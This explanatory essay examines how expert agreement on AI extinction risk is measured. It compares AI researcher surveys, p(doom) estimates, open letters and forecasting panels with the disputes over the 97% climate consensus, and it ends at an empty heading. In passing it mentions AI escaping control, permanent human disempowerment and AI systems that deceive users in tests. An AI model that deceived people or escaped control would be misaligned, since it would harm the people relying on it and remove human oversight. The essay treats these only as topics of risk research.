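# How to measure expert agreement on AI extinction risk

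## What is being measured when experts are asked about AI extinction risk?

Extinction risk from AI is the probability that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. There are no past cases to calculate it from, so public discussion relies heavily on expert opinion. Researchers and campaigners collect those opinions through open letters, questionnaires and forecasting contests, and the results become headlines about what AI experts believe. Many of these headlines seem to contradict one another.

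Two of them are a good place to start. In January 2024 newspapers reported on a large survey of AI researchers in which, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* put it, half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to human extinction or something similar. Two years later a team at University College London, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reported that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. (Existential risk is a looser term that usually takes in extinction and other permanent catastrophes.)

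Both results can be true of the same people because the two teams asked different questions. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research organisation AI Impacts asked for a probability. In 2024, the London team asked for the one thing that worried people most. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, the figure from the first survey, may well answer "misinformation" in the second if they also expect fake videos to spoil every election from now on.

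The 5% also covers more than extinction. Grace's team asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and disempowerment, a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, could leave everyone alive. An answer of 5% doesn't show how much of that probability the respondent assigned to extinction. People who cite these surveys tend to leave out disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, reports a mean answer of 14.4% to one version of the question simply as "extinction risk".

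P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, is defined even more loosely. Some people use it to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Shendruk (2026) defines it as the probability of human extinction and then lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%. But Amodei's estimate was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Shendruk also quotes an Anthropic researcher's estimate for "the next decade", made in September 2026, and a few lines later presents it as an estimate for 2030.

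The researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, in support of a departing colleague whose resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. His figure is much of the reason the subject became public in 2026. Within days of his statement, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll on the question. Axios also reported that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while most other people hear a safety warning of the kind that would ground an aircraft.

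Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". That seems fair, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose estimate of 10–20% is among the most quoted, has described such estimates in much the same way. But a survey of hunches still measures the spread of opinion in a field. Grace defends her survey on this ground in *FAQ*, arguing that people used to assume nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that the answers show this is wrong even if they are poor forecasts. O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for a probability is itself the mistake, because it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied and unsure their views are. The two teams therefore disagree about what is worth measuring as well as about the result.

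### Four claims that are easy to run together

An expert might accept any of the following:

- Extinction from AI is possible.
- Its probability exceeds some stated figure, such as 1% or 10%.
- Reducing the risk deserves priority over other uses of money and attention.
- AI development should slow down.

People who agree that AI could cause human extinction may still disagree widely about how likely it is. Someone who answers one in a million and someone who answers one in two both accept that it could happen. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appears on Shendruk's list at "more than 0%", which is enough to count as accepting the possibility. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, has called an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which doesn't rule it out either.

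The probability of extinction also does not determine how high a priority the risk should be, because that depends on what is at stake and whether anyone can do anything useful about it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute while admitting that he did not know how worried to be. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that if mathematicians could lower the probability by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is 0.001 times a world population of just over eight billion, whatever the starting probability, so a person can accept that the risk is a priority without accepting any particular estimate of it.

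*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an advanced AI to do what people want and not just what they literally ask for. About 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

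The step from priority to a slowdown fails more visibly. In the same survey 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it has, but only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster. Even if everyone in the slower camp also wanted more safety research, about another 35% of researchers would want the research without the slowdown. (The 70% needs some care, too. Grace's team defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret, so a person could favour more of it and never think about extinction.)

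A public appeal can also stop short of calling for a slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. A signatory can consistently want the ability to slow down and oppose using it this year. Other people want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as jobs or cyberattacks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This result measures support for a policy and can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

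Sceptics make the same kind of mistake. A member of the London team titled an article about their survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not". The 3% is the share of researchers whose top worry is existential risk, so this reading counts a researcher who ranks it second as unconcerned.

### Five ways to collect expert opinion

A **signed statement** is a prewritten text to which people who agree with it add their names. The best-known one on AI extinction risk is a single sentence from May 2023, reproduced in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). It states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it gives no probability. The signatures show who was willing to endorse that wording in public, but not who read it and declined.

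In a **survey**, the organisers draw up a list of people, put the same questions to all of them or to random subsets, and tabulate the answers. Unlike a list of signatures, the results show disagreement, though the organisers still choose the questions. One variant is the Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts to study which risks deserve priority.

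A **count of published papers** measures the positions experts take in print. Researchers search a database for articles on a topic, sort them by whether they endorse a claim, reject it or take no position, and report the shares. Climate research made the method famous. Most of the argument over such counts is about the papers that take no position, because leaving them out can turn a modest share into an overwhelming one.

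In a **forecasting panel**, a recruited group assigns probabilities to precisely worded events with a closing date, often after members have debated each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute assembled 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity by 2100. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The online platform Metaculus runs a version that any user can join. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), its mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. Panels are appealing because their members can have track records, but those records come from questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has one for extinction.

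The last type is the **assessment report**, a text that a committee agrees on after reading the evidence. According to Axios, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 concludes, among other things, that present systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Unlike a questionnaire, a committee can weigh evidence, but the agreed wording doesn't show how many members wanted something stronger or weaker. A judgment about today's systems also gives no probability for later ones.

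### The vocabulary of surveys

A survey's **sampling frame** is the list of people from which it draws respondents, so anyone missing from the list has no chance of being asked. Grace's team used people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready list of AI researchers, so they built one from the names on papers in an online repository. Both frames leave out engineers who never publish.

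The **response rate** is the share of the people invited who answer. If the association gives out 100 forms and gets 30 back, the rate is 30%. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%. A low rate creates a risk of **nonresponse bias**, the error that arises when those who answer differ in their views from those who do not. Cyclists are more likely to return a form about a bicycle shed than people who have never owned a bicycle, so the 30 forms will exaggerate the demand for a shed.

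Experts' reasons for not responding to a survey matter as much as how many don't respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, told Scientific American that he declined the 2023 survey after reading it because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not usually answer strangers who ask her for more work. Refusals like Dietterich's bias the result because his reason for declining is related to his opinion about the risk, while those like Mitchell's bias it only if busy people hold different views from the rest, which she suspects may be the case.

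A selection artifact is a result that comes from who was invited, who answered or who signed, rather than from what the whole group thinks. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was between 40% and 60%, while the median among researchers in that survey had been 5%. Selection probably explains much of the gap, but the organisers also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later, which may explain some of it.

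A **framing effect** is a change in answers caused by the wording, format or order of the questions when their substance stays the same. For example, residents will like the shed better if they hear that it will leave 95% of the garden untouched than if they hear that it will take up 5%. A result that depends on how the questions are presented is a framing artifact. The conflict between the 5% and the 3% is not purely a framing artifact, because estimating a probability is a different task from naming a greatest worry.

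The **denominator** is the number of people or papers that could have been counted. Forty signatures in favour of the shed represent almost everyone in a building of 45 residents, but only 2% of an estate of 2,000. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the dangers of AI. To interpret that number, we need to know how many mathematician Fellows could have signed. Eligibility rules also affect the count. In his introduction to *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

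### Consensus, majority and median

A consensus exists when nearly everyone in a group holds the same view, while a majority requires only more than half. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and it can be an answer that hardly anyone agrees with.

The median answer alone does not show whether experts agree. If 101 researchers each estimate the probability of extinction and all answer 5%, the median is 5% and there is a consensus. If 50 answer 0%, one answers 5% and 50 answer 90%, the median is still 5%, although only one researcher gave that answer. The answers to the AI Impacts survey fall between these extremes. Their mean was about three times their median, which happens when a minority gives much higher numbers than the rest.

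The headline that half of researchers gave 5% or more is another way of reporting a median of 5%. At least half of the answers are always at or above the median, and at least half are at or below it, so "half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less" would have been just as accurate.

Advocates sometimes present a minority view as a consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that ought to be addressed. The survey evidence it offers is that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Because the claim is about priority, the 70% who wanted more safety research would have been better evidence, though even that large majority is short of near-unanimity.

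## What did the dispute over the climate consensus teach about counting experts?

Researchers have tried harder to measure consensus in climate science than in any other field. Since 2004, several teams have counted the experts or papers that agree that humans are causing global warming, and the best-known result is 97%. Critics have attacked that number for more than a decade, and one group reanalyzed the 11,944 papers behind it and arrived at 0.3%. Both sides did the arithmetic correctly, but they made different choices about what to count. Anyone who counts AI experts faces the same choices.

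The disputed claim is about attribution, or how much of the measured warming each possible cause explains. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has stated this claim with growing confidence. Harper (2021) traces the wording from "the balance of evidence suggests" in 1996 to "an established fact" in 2021. Researchers began measuring the consensus because many politicians and much of the public, encouraged by industry campaigns, believed that scientists were still divided.

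### Counting papers and counting people

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes checked whether official reports had glossed over dissent about climate change. She sorted 928 abstracts (summaries of research papers) from 1993 to 2003 and found none that rejected human-caused warming. She counted 75% as accepting it, including every paper on the effects of climate change or on ways to limit it, because she assumed that such papers implicitly accept the human cause. John Cook's team later sorted almost the same set, 894 papers, under stricter rules. They also found no rejections, but they counted only 28% as endorsing human-caused warming and 72% as taking no position.

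The search terms also mattered. In *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005), the journal *Science* corrected Oreskes's stated search phrase from "climate change" to "global climate change". The economist Richard Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, ran a similar search and got 13,458 papers with "global" and 53,359 without it.

Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman instead invited 10,257 Earth scientists at universities and government research centres to take a two-minute online survey, and 3,146 (31%) completed it. Of these, 82% agreed that human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. The survey's well-known 97% figure comes from the 77 respondents who named climate science as their field and had devoted more than half of their recent papers to climate change, of whom 75 agreed. If those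 77 were a random sample of all such specialists, sampling error alone would leave the true share anywhere between about 91% and 99%. Among economic geologists, who study ores and fuels, 48 of 103 agreed.

The question was also loose enough that a person who blamed humans for a third of the warming could agree. Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey ten years later and reported the results in *Consensus revisited* (2021). They confirmed respondents' expertise independently instead of relying on their own descriptions, and changed the question to say that the Earth is warming "mostly" because of human activity. Of 153 confirmed climate experts, 98.7% agreed, including all of those with at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years. Agreement among meteorologists rose from 64% in the first survey to 91%.

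In 2010, William Anderegg's team listed 1,372 researchers whose positions they could identify from public documents such as signed statements, rather than from abstracts or questionnaires. They then compared the publications and citations of those who accepted the consensus with those of researchers who doubted it. *Scientific expertise lacking among 'doubters' of climate change, says Stanford-led analysis* (2010) describes how the team ranked more than 900 of the researchers on these measures. Among the 200 who had published most, 97–98% accepted the consensus. Across the whole list, 66% did, but that figure is a poor measure of scientists' views because it depends on which documents the team happened to collect.

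Critics questioned whether the two camps were real groups. Anderegg and his co-authors answered on the blog RealClimate that only three of the 1,372 people appeared in both, and that two of those had signed a statement they did not support. That settles whether the camps were distinct, but it doesn't help with scientists who never sign anything. Ranking by publications is also a problem. Tol argues that a paper on the effects of climate change is harder to publish if it denies the human cause. To the extent he is right, a publication count makes sceptics look less expert than they are.

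The most detailed survey, *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* by Verheggen, Strengers and colleagues, asked about 6,550 people in 2012 what share of the warming since the mid-twentieth century came from greenhouse gases. Of the 1,868 who answered, about 85% said greenhouse gases were the dominant cause. Among respondents with more than ten climate papers, the figure was 90%.

They had also deliberately invited known critics. According to PBL (2015), the Dutch environmental agency that ran the survey, people who had signed statements against mainstream climate science made up almost 5% of respondents, and about half of these had published on the subject only outside peer-reviewed journals. Even if all of them rejected the consensus, leaving them out would raise the overall 85% only to just under 90%. The top group also has a flaw, because respondents reported their own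 publication counts. Verheggen (2014) notes in *FAQ for the article “Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming”* that the sceptical signatories claimed more papers than Google Scholar showed for them.

### How one dataset yields 97%, 33% and 0.3%

Cook's 2013 study is the source of the number most people have heard. His team recruited 24 volunteers through the climate website Skeptical Science, and they rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two volunteers rated nearly every abstract, seeing only its title and text, and a third person decided where they could not agree. The scale had seven levels:

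- Level 1 states that humans are the main cause of recent warming.
- Level 2 states that humans are causing warming but gives no share.
- Level 3 only implies it, for instance by treating stored carbon as a way to limit climate change.
- Level 4 takes no position.
- Levels 5 to 7 run from implied rejection to an explicit statement that humans caused less than half.

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, give the count at every level. There were 64 abstracts at level 1, 922 at level 2 and 2,910 at level 3, which makes 3,896 endorsements. The three levels of rejection had 54, 15 and 9, or 78 together. Another 7,930 took no position, and the team put 40 down as expressing uncertainty about the cause. (The 40 is an estimate. As Tol points out, the raters found 5 such abstracts in a sample of 1,000 and scaled up.)

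From these counts a reader can produce almost any level of agreement.

| What counts as agreement | Out of which abstracts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement at any level | Those that endorse, reject or express uncertainty | 3,896 ÷ 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Endorsement at any level | All | 3,896 ÷ 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Explicit endorsement (levels 1 and 2) | All | 986 ÷ 11,944 | 8.3% |
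| Humans explicitly the main cause (level 1) | All | 64 ÷ 11,944 | 0.5% |
| Level 1 as re-rated by Legates and colleagues | All | 41 ÷ 11,944 | 0.3% |
| Level 1 | Those at level 1 or level 7 | 64 ÷ 73 | 87.7% |
| Anything except level 7 | All | 11,935 ÷ 11,944 | 99.9% |

The figure drops from 97% to 33% when the denominator includes the 7,930 abstracts that state no position. It drops to 0.3% when the definition of consensus is also narrowed to an explicit statement that humans are the main cause of warming. Legates, Soon and colleagues (2015) made both changes in *Climate Consensus and ‘Misinformation’* and defended the narrow definition as the standard meaning of the consensus. Monckton, one of the four authors, explains in *The 0.3% “Consensus”* that they also excluded 23 of the 64 abstracts that Cook's raters had counted under that definition because, in their view, the raters had misread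 them.

The narrow definition is reasonable, but it is a problem when the denominator includes so many papers that had no reason to mention the subject. By the same rule, only 9 of the 11,944 abstracts, or less than 0.1%, explicitly put the human contribution below half. Because so few abstracts count for either side, the percentages mostly reflect how rarely abstracts discuss the question.

Monckton concedes that more than 0.3% of climate scientists may hold the view. He objects to assuming that scientists believe "what they have neither said nor written". That objection is fair, but it applies equally to treating silence as doubt.

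To check whether papers with neutral abstracts took a position elsewhere in the text, Cook's team emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers in full. 1,200 replied. Of the papers whose abstracts the volunteers had rated as taking no position, the authors rated 55% as endorsing human-caused warming. Across all 2,142 papers that authors rated, the share endorsing it was 63%, higher than in the volunteers' ratings, while the share among papers with a position stayed at 97%. This is useful evidence that many papers take the mainstream view even though their abstracts take no position. It isn't conclusive, because only 14% of the authors replied, and those who disliked the project may have ignored the email.

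The objection about definitions is stronger than the 0.3% figure. A post at Econlib complained that Cook had elsewhere described the 97% as agreement that humans are the *main* cause, when most of the abstracts behind it stated or implied only that humans are *a* cause. The counts support this, since only 64 of the 3,896 endorsements are at level 1. Among the 73 abstracts at level 1 or level 7, the two quantified extremes, agreement was about 88%. Cook's side has a decent answer in the authors' ratings of their own papers. Skeptical Science reports that authors placed 237 full papers at level 1 or level 7, and 228 of those (96%) were at level 1. So the claim of agreement that humans are the main cause holds up, though on much less evidence than "97% of 12,000 papers" suggests.

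The result had changed again by the time it reached the public. A tweet in President Obama's name announced that 97% of scientists agreed climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". Cook had counted papers rather than scientists, and Monckton is right that the raters had not checked whether the papers called climate change dangerous.

### Errors, irrelevant papers and people who answer "don't know"

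Tol made a different kind of attack. He accepted the definition and went after the quality of the ratings. From how often the two volunteers had disagreed, he estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were still wrong. He then assumed that the remaining errors would move in the same directions as the ones the team had already corrected, and the consensus fell from 98% to 91%. (He started at 98% because he left out the 40 uncertain abstracts.)

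The 2014 reply shows that Tol wrongly applied one pattern of correction to every rating level, although the levels behaved very differently. When raters disagreed about an abstract with no position, only 1.8% of the cases ended as rejections, but Tol's calculation counted 55% of the supposed errors as rejections. This created about 300 rejections, although the volunteers' first ratings had contained only about 110. Using the observed pattern instead brings the consensus figure back to 97%.

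Tol's point about relevance is harder to dismiss. Most of the papers were about the effects of climate change or about policy, and their authors don't specialize in its causes. A tax economist who writes about carbon taxes takes the human cause for granted, and people who doubt it are less likely to take up such work. Tol argued that Cook had measured how much the wider field trusts a small group of attribution researchers. The consensus in Cook's data drops to 92.8% when only papers on methods and past climates are counted, and to 89.9% after a further adjustment for misrated papers. Both figures are still very high, and Tol himself wrote that he had "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct".

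Two years later he collected estimates from earlier studies that ranged from 7% to 100%. Cook replied jointly with researchers who had run six other counts and found agreement of 90–100% among publishing climate scientists. The 7% came from a subgroup of Verheggen's respondents chosen because they had signed statements against the mainstream view. Selecting people for their opinion and then counting how many hold it can't measure expert agreement, and a survey on AI risk could just as easily make this mistake by selecting people who are worried as by selecting people who aren't.

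Verheggen's survey also led to a dispute over the denominator. On the question that asked for a percentage, 22% of respondents chose "unknown", "I do not know" or "other". Agreement is 66% if they are included in the total. One blogger calculated a lower figure, 43–47%, by taking the numerator from a follow-up question about confidence. Verheggen (2015), in *PBL survey shows strong scientific consensus*, replied that these respondents gave no definite answer because the question was hard. Of the 129 who gave no definite answer and left a comment, 100 had said it was hard. On an easier question, about which factor contributed most, only 4% gave no definite answer, and agreement was 83% even with those people in the total.

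He also imagines a survey that asked for the human share of warming to the nearest percentage point. Nearly everyone would have declined to answer, and the critics' method would have found hardly any consensus. This argument is persuasive for climate because there was a second question to check against. Without one, a "don't know" could mean either that the question is badly designed or that the respondent has no idea.

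In the newest large count, *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) searched for papers from 2012 to 2020 without requiring the word "global" and rated a random 3,000 of the 88,125 they found. They removed 282 that were not about climate science, and four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical. They reported 99.85% agreement when they counted papers that stated no position as part of the consensus, and 99.53% when they left those papers out.

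The geologist James Powell argues that papers on plate tectonics no longer state that continents move, so a count of explicit agreement would find no consensus among them. Skeptical Science reports that Powell counted climate papers from 2013 and 2014 and found five explicit rejections of human-caused warming among 24,210. He treated all the others as agreement, which gave a consensus of 99.98%.

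In the 2021 study's full table of ratings, only 845 of the 2,718 abstracts (31%) endorsed human-caused warming at any level, including 19 (0.7% of the total) that named humans as the main cause. Those shares are about as low as in Cook's data, even though the team found almost no dissent in the literature. Such low shares are therefore compatible with near-unanimity, though they can't establish it.

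Lynas and colleagues also wrote software to pick out abstracts with words typical of sceptical papers, such as "cosmic" and "rays". They read the 1,000 that seemed most likely to be sceptical and found 28 that were. Cook's search terms would have missed most of the sceptical papers in the study, so Tol was right to worry about the search, even though the effect on the total was tiny.

### What carries over to AI

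Anyone who cites a percentage should also state the exact proposition it refers to. Within a few months of Cook's paper, people were confusing the claims that humans are "a cause" of global warming, that they are "the main cause", and that the warming is "dangerous". Similarly, reports on the AI Impacts survey leave out the word "disempowerment".

Anyone reporting a consensus figure should publish the denominator and separately count the people who skipped the question or answered "don't know". The dispute made progress mainly because Cook's team published enough data for hostile readers to compute their own figures. The team did withhold the identities of individual raters and the times of the ratings, citing the volunteers' anonymity, and Tol used this against them. The organisers of a survey of AI researchers should likewise report how many people they invited, how many started the survey,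 and how many reached the question about extinction and left it blank.

Surveys should also report results by level of expertise, because an average over a mixed group hides how agreement varies with it. In the climate surveys, agreement repeatedly rose with specialisation. This was informative because scientists can study the climate without having decided beforehand what is warming it. The same pattern would be much harder to interpret in AI, because people who already think extinction is a serious possibility have more reason to specialise in it than people who find the idea silly. The self-selection Tol complained about moved the climate figure by a few points, but in AI it could account for most of the gap between safety specialists and everyone else. An AI survey should still publish the breakdown, but without assuming that the most specialised group is the best informed.

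Finally, researchers should compare results from methods with different weaknesses. Counts of abstracts miss views that experts hold but don't write down, and surveys miss experts who don't reply. Both kinds of climate study found more than 90% agreement among active specialists, which is some evidence that the agreement is real. But the studies are less independent than they look. Cook was a co-author of Verheggen's survey and of the 2021 repeat of Doran's. Verheggen's team took about 6,000 of their names from papers found with Cook's search phrases, and Lynas's team used Cook's rating scale. AI surveys that share a mailing list or a questionnaire would have the same weakness.

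### Where the comparison fails

Climate attribution explains warming that thermometers have already recorded, and rival explanations have to fit that record. If the Sun were responsible, for example, its output should have gone up. Verheggen's questionnaire included the answer that the Sun had contributed nothing because it had been "slightly cooling over that period". An expert who gives the wrong cause can be shown the data, and when nearly all specialists agree after decades of such checking, the data are a good explanation for their agreement.

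An estimate of extinction risk from AI is a forecast, and no record exists against which a researcher who answers 1% and another who answers 30% could compare their models. Both can hold their views for years without an observation that contradicts either. Researchers in such a field might agree because they have reasoned well about how AI systems work, or equally because they have read the same few authors. A count cannot distinguish these explanations, whereas in climate science there is a large body of measurements to consult instead.

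Verheggen's survey also asked for a forecast, which is a closer parallel to the AI question. It asked for the likely range of sea level rise by 2100 and let respondents make their own assumptions about future emissions. Only about 60% of those still taking the survey gave an estimate, although 78% had given a definite answer to the harder question about the causes of past warming. Having to fill in a number probably put some people off, and PBL suspects that a few answered in metres instead of centimetres. Even so, these were climate researchers forecasting a quantity with a long measured history and well-understood physics, and AI researchers have neither when they forecast extinction.

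The two questions also have different kinds of answers. "Did humans cause more than half of the warming?" has a yes or no answer, so it makes sense to report the share of experts who say yes. The probability of extinction is a number between 0 and 100%, so measuring "consensus" as a share requires picking a threshold. If everyone in a survey answers between 2% and 8%, then 100% of them put the risk above 1% and none put it above 10%.

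Counting abstracts would work worst of all, because most AI papers are about a method or an application and seldom take a position on extinction. Suppose that out of 10,000 AI abstracts, 50 call extinction a real risk, 10 deny it and the rest don't mention it. Cook's method would give 83% agreement, the critics' denominator 0.5%, and Powell's rule 99.9%. In climate research there was a decent argument for counting silence as agreement, because a paper on how warming affects fisheries usually takes the accepted cause of warming for granted. But a paper on faster image recognition doesn't depend on any view about extinction, so its silence can't be counted as agreement or disagreement.

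Counting abstracts could still be useful for narrower claims about AI that concern measured results, such as whether present systems deceive their users in tests. That would be close to what Cook did. The count would show what the field has observed so far, but estimating the probability of extinction from it would take a separate argument.

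## Who counts as an expert on extinction from AI?

No profession covers all the subjects needed to judge the risk of extinction from AI. Estimating the probability requires a view on how fast AI will improve, whether people can control systems far more capable than themselves, whether anything could kill every human, and what governments and companies would do to prevent extinction. Climate researchers could identify their specialists by checking who had published on the causes of warming, but there is no equivalent check for this question.

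Each side uses gaps in the other's expertise to dismiss it. Sceptics often argue that leading safety researchers can't judge the risk because they don't write code, according to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which catalogues such arguments and the replies to them. The usual reply is that engineers who build AI are not automatically experts on its safety. Both objections have some merit, because everyone who assesses extinction risk from AI has to judge some questions outside their own field. The survey cites the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's work on this problem, known as "epistemic trespassing".

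### What each group knows

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish on machine learning. These researchers know how to train AI systems and where the methods fail, but most of them work on narrow technical problems, which doesn't require skill at predicting how the field as a whole will affect the world.

Staff at the leading AI companies see new models before anyone else. The public knows their views mostly from letters and individual statements, which are a poor guide to the views of the whole workforce. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate made headlines in 2026, leads an alignment team at Anthropic, so he is both a safety researcher and a company employee. Jacob Coxon, the colleague whose resignation Hubinger supported, has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. TechSpot (2026) reported Coxon's impression that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake, that people at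 Anthropic have, and that senior staff worry most. If he is right, a poll's result would depend on the respondents' company and seniority.

AI safety researchers have spent the most time studying how to control AI, but people who already worry about extinction are more likely to enter the field, so agreement among these researchers is hard to interpret.

Forecasters are practised at turning vague beliefs into probabilities, but they often know less about the technology and have no track record on events of this kind. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the AI specialists. In a later exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, all of the worried participants were domain experts and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. (The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so this doesn't show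 how common either view is.)

Estimating extinction risk also requires judging whether an AI that has escaped control, or a terrorist with a very capable AI assistant, would go on to kill everyone. Biologists know what it would take for a pathogen to reach every isolated population, and security specialists know how infrastructure fails and how governments behave in a crisis. Their knowledge is very important here, even though they may have little idea of what AI will be able to do in 2040. Respondents to the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before an AI catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, and training in machine learning doesn't help much in answering that question.

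Some panels mix these professions, but their organisers have asked about smaller disasters. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues drew experts from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries, as MIT Sloan (2026) reported. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continues as usual. But the study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while extinction would mean about 8 billion deaths.

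### How much the choice of group matters

The clearest way to see how the choice of experts affects the results is to ask different groups the same questions. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Most of the figures people now compare come from separate surveys that asked different questions.

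The starkest contrast is with a February 2026 poll of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's future. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%.

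| Group | Asked | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors (1,321 answers) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None stated | 5% |
| AI safety leaders at the summit (59) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause stated | Before 2100 | 25% |
| AI specialists in the forecasting tournament (29) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
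| Superforecasters in the same tournament (88) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The safety leaders' median estimate is five times that of the machine-learning authors, but their mean estimate is only about twice as high (34% against 16.2%).

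The gap comes partly from the surveys' wording and timing, as well as from who answered. The summit's question didn't mention AI, so it covered extinction from any cause. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed in that time.

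Commenters on the published results objected to the choice of attendees. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the outlook of a particular cluster of organisations, had given them essays by central members of that cluster to read, and had then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. This critic guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organisers agreed that an event about existential risk selects for such views, but thought that many attendees had answered before reading the essays.

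The objection is fair, whatever effect the essays had, because people who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to be invited. Within the safety field, the direction of the selection effect is less clear, because the groups outside the cluster include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have tended to be even more pessimistic.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had run into the same difficulty five years earlier. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% overall, 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI. Another survey that year went to a wider set of organisations and got 75 replies. Its median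 for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, even though its definition also covered deliberate misuse. Of the people who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. The questionnaires also differed in wording and format, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the mix of organisations.

Bensinger's other question was about harm from too little technical safety research. He was a well-connected insider, but he overestimated how worried his colleagues were about this risk. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put it above 10%, and only 11 of the 19 he could check did.

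### Do the least worried know the least?

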